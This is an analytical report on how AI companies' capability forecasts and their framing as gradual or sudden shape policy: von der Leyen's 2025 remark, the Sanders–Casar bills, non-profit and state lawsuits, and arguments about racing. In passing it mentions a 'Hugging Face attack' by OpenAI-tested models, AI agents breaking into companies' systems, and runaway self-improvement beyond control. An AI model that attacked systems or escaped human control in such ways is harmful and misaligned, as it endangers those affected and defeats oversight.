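A survey of AI researchers shows that experts' forecasts are sensitive to wording. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The two milestones are very similar, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116. The survey did not test whether describing progress as gradual or sudden changes support for safety measures.

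The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, but about 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority. So experts can support some of the same safety measures even if they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

An AI company could test framing by sending each employee one of two descriptions of the same forecast and asking privately about audits, slowdowns and pauses. Employees would have to avoid comparing versions, and the response rate would need to be high. If 1,334 people answered, as in Anthropic's survey, the smallest reliably detectable effect would be about 0.15, slightly larger than the effects of whole warnings on public support for government action.

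## How company forecasts reach policymakers

The employees addressed their statement to the US government, but officials had already been repeating chief executives' forecasts for more than a year. Some of these forecasts are easy to trace from an interview or essay to a speech, bill or court filing. It is much harder to show that a forecast changed what an official wanted to do, because politicians also look for quotations that support what they already want.

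### Von der Leyen's "next year"

On 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

Von der Leyen was comparing two forecasts made about five years apart, between which the expected date had moved 24 years closer. That shift shows how much forecasters had changed their minds. AI could have improved smoothly the whole time, even though her comparison makes it sound like there was a sudden break.

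The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission where the forecast came from. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually named statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei had written in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. If the Commission relied on that passage, the speech omitted his caveat.

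In November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her remark, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They called the executives' claims "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science", and warned that hype could lead to harmful policies. More than 200 people eventually signed the request.

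The forecast has held up better than its critics expected, since AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures by late 2026. But the scientists were right that a public body should have had more evidence than the statements of three people who sell AI or the chips it runs on.

Von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget, not for safety measures. Her reason was that the EU allocates 90% of the current budget in advance and can't easily respond to surprises. She also mentioned floods, heatwaves and the war in Ukraine, so she would probably have asked for the same thing without mentioning AI.

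The Commission made a similar forecast in its AI Continent plan, which is largely about building more computing infrastructure. It claimed that the next frontier models should "unlock a leap in capabilities" towards AGI, and treated this as a reason to build faster. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who helped write the scientists' letter, quote the claim in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* and object that the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years despite the environmental harm.

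### The Sanders bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of large technology companies, relied on executives' words much more directly. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, drafted in March 2026, would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that protect workers and local communities and require federal approval of AI products before release. The bill's findings, which give the reasons for it, consist almost entirely of statements by business leaders and AI researchers.

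Four of the ten warnings in the first list include a date. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for example, expected AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Only Demis Hassabis compared the pace of change with that of an earlier period, predicting a revolution ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial revolution.

Amodei gave the most sudden-sounding warning, that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". In the same January essay, he described AI progress as a smooth increase and asked governments to intervene as little as possible. Sanders used Amodei's description but called for a moratorium instead, which shows that policymakers can accept a company's alarming forecast and reject its modest request.

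In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

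The company statements cited in support of Sanders and Casar's bill were mostly promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office points out that Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar presented the bill as a way to make the companies keep these promises, and argued that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents showed the danger had arrived. Their case doesn't depend on a future jump in capabilities, though Casar did stress speed, saying it had taken only four years to get from the first ChatGPT to models that nobody could properly control.

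The ban needs a dividing line. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Including "match" would extend the ban to much of what other people call AGI. The definition also has the same problem as the "can" and "cannot" lists, because AI improves gradually and a court would have to decide at what point it had become illegal.

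*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of Congress, though Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce the bill when the new session starts in January.

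On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler responded to the same events with a much milder proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. According to Common Dreams, the guidelines would be voluntary for companies.

### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) treats the defendants' warnings about AI as admissions and agrees with them, stating that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's fear of "civilization destruction", and a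 Google DeepMind paper on how AGI could cause severe harm.

The scientists in Brussels dismissed Amodei's and Altman's claims as marketing, while the plaintiffs in San Francisco present the two men's warnings as proof of danger. Both groups want governments to be tougher on AI companies.

The plaintiffs use the most discontinuous framing of any of these cases. They write that the companies expect to reach "a critical moment" soon, when AI starts improving itself without human help and a "runaway process" makes it impossible to control. Some company statements resemble this, but the plaintiffs leave out how gradually the companies expect to get there. Later that month, Amodei described self-improvement as a spectrum with no obvious starting point.

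The non-profits want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). This would stop even slow progress. The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into better ones, which corresponds to the runaway process described in the complaint.

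The judge may reject the complaint on the grounds that frightening forecasts don't prove an unfair business practice. The plaintiffs also cite past incidents, and Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

The case could still affect what companies are willing to say. Anthropic's lawyers listed extreme risks in its securities filing partly to protect the company from its investors, and the non-profits now quote the filing against it. Talking about a slowdown also carries legal risk. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a September suit by subscribers who accuse the companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown and making subscriptions less valuable. If frank forecasts keep leading to lawsuits, companies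 may publish fewer forecasts, and policymakers would lose one of their main sources of information about unreleased systems.

### Officials who doubt the forecasts

Some officials have used slow progress as an argument against alarm. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that these narratives assumed a rapid takeoff, in which one model improves itself and leaves the rest behind, but that the leading models were performing at similar levels. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Sacks had signed a few weeks earlier, already called for deregulation, so the slow progress he described in August can't have been the original reason for that policy.

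An official can also accept the most dramatic warnings about AI and still prefer light regulation. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. But he said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it couldn't write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand. He set up a government institute to test AI models instead.

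Doubts about dramatic forecasts don't always lead to lighter rules. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. Bonta argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument is more useful to a prosecutor than describing the attack as a sudden break, because OpenAI would be harder to blame for something nobody could have foreseen.

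### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials in US counties, cities and townships, 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose sharply:

| Officials | 2022 | 2023 | Increase | Increase as a share of those not in favour in 2022 |
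|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% | 18 points | 41% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | 25 points | 44% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | 9 points | 36% |

Support seems to have increased much more among Republicans than among Democrats, but far more Republicans were undecided or opposed to begin with. The two increases are fairly similar as a share of the people left to persuade.

Officials also became more pessimistic about the long run. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. By 2023, the figures were 22% and 55%.

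An increase of 18 points equals a d of about 0.38, which is around three times the effect of a whole warning in the experiments on the public. The comparison is loose because the officials had lived through months of news. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT, and they didn't ask whether officials saw AI progress as gradual or sudden. Specialists could see ChatGPT as part of a trend that had been running for years, but most officials had never used anything like it. Hatz and colleagues expect further jumps in support for regulation as AI advances.

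The officials answered these surveys before AI agents were doing days of work or breaking into other companies' systems, and most thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. They also aren't representative of members of Congress, who have specialised staff and hear from far more lobbyists. Still, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and may depend heavily on whoever explains it to them.

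### How policymakers differ from survey respondents

Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They reported in 2018 that describing equivalent options in different ways strongly affected the politicians' choices about risk. Experience in office evidently doesn't prevent the kind of mistake people make in the disease problem.

The closest experiment on AI policy was published in 2023 by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI. Some legislators received a story, some received expert information, and others received a neutral email. The story and the expert information got about as much engagement as each other, and both got more than the neutral email. This suggests that a vivid account of AI can get a legislator to read further. But the emails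 didn't vary how they described the pace of AI progress, and opening a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for an audit.

Legislators also hear conflicting messages from AI companies when deciding how to vote. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused the signatories of fighting to weaken or block safeguards at the same time. Public Citizen is suing three of the signatories, so it isn't neutral, but OpenAI's record on SB 1047 fits the accusation. A lawmaker who hears the warning from a chief executive and objections from the company's lobbyists may reasonably pay more attention to the objections, since they concern the bill up for a vote.

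Public opinion also influences legislators. In an experiment in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent randomly chosen state legislators the results of a poll in their own districts on a spending proposal. These legislators voted more in line with local opinion than colleagues who hadn't received the results. A warning about AI could therefore influence Congress through the public, even if it doesn't persuade any member directly. But the public already favours strict rules, so members who ignore this probably have other reasons, such as party loyalty, donors or fear of China.

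### Does a sudden takeoff call for a race?

People who warn of a sudden takeoff usually want governments to slow AI down, but the same warning could convince a government to speed up, because coming second could be a disaster if the first country to build superintelligence gains a permanent advantage.

Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If the length of the tasks its AI can do doubles every four months, its systems will always be able to handle tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's systems can. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, that ratio rises from 3.6 in month 12 to 8 in month 24 and about 96 in month 34. Acceleration makes a small lead far more valuable, but it also leaves less time to notice a dangerous mistake, so people can use the same curve to argue for racing or for slowing down.

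There is some evidence of the racing effect. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission treated AGI as something a country acquires, like an atomic bomb. Combs reports that campaigners accuse technology executives of encouraging this view by describing a race that governments can win through investment.

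But governments also race without expecting a takeoff, because ordinary economic rivalry is enough to justify it. The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale regulation because it fears losing ground to China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The administration's AI Action Plan called for a race without predicting AGI.

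Predictions of sudden change don't always encourage countries to race. In the findings of his March bill, Sanders cites Hassabis and Amodei as willing to support a pause or slowdown if other countries joined in. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, in an attempt to slow AI development without letting a rival catch up.

Public opinion gives politicians some room to choose safety over speed. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The poll didn't test whether people would give the same answer after reading that China was about to reach superintelligence first.

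Whether a prediction of sudden change encourages a race probably depends on what people expect the winner to get. An official who thinks the winning country will control its superintelligence has a reason to hurry, while one who thinks nobody will control it has little reason to get there first and can tell a rival government that it would lose too. The US government's position may be moving slightly in this direction. Swenson reports that Trump still favours rapid development but has said he is open to more guardrails. The main result so far is the White House accord of 29 September, in which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to commission outside safety checks. The accord sets no mandatory timeline and no penalty for companies that fail to do so.
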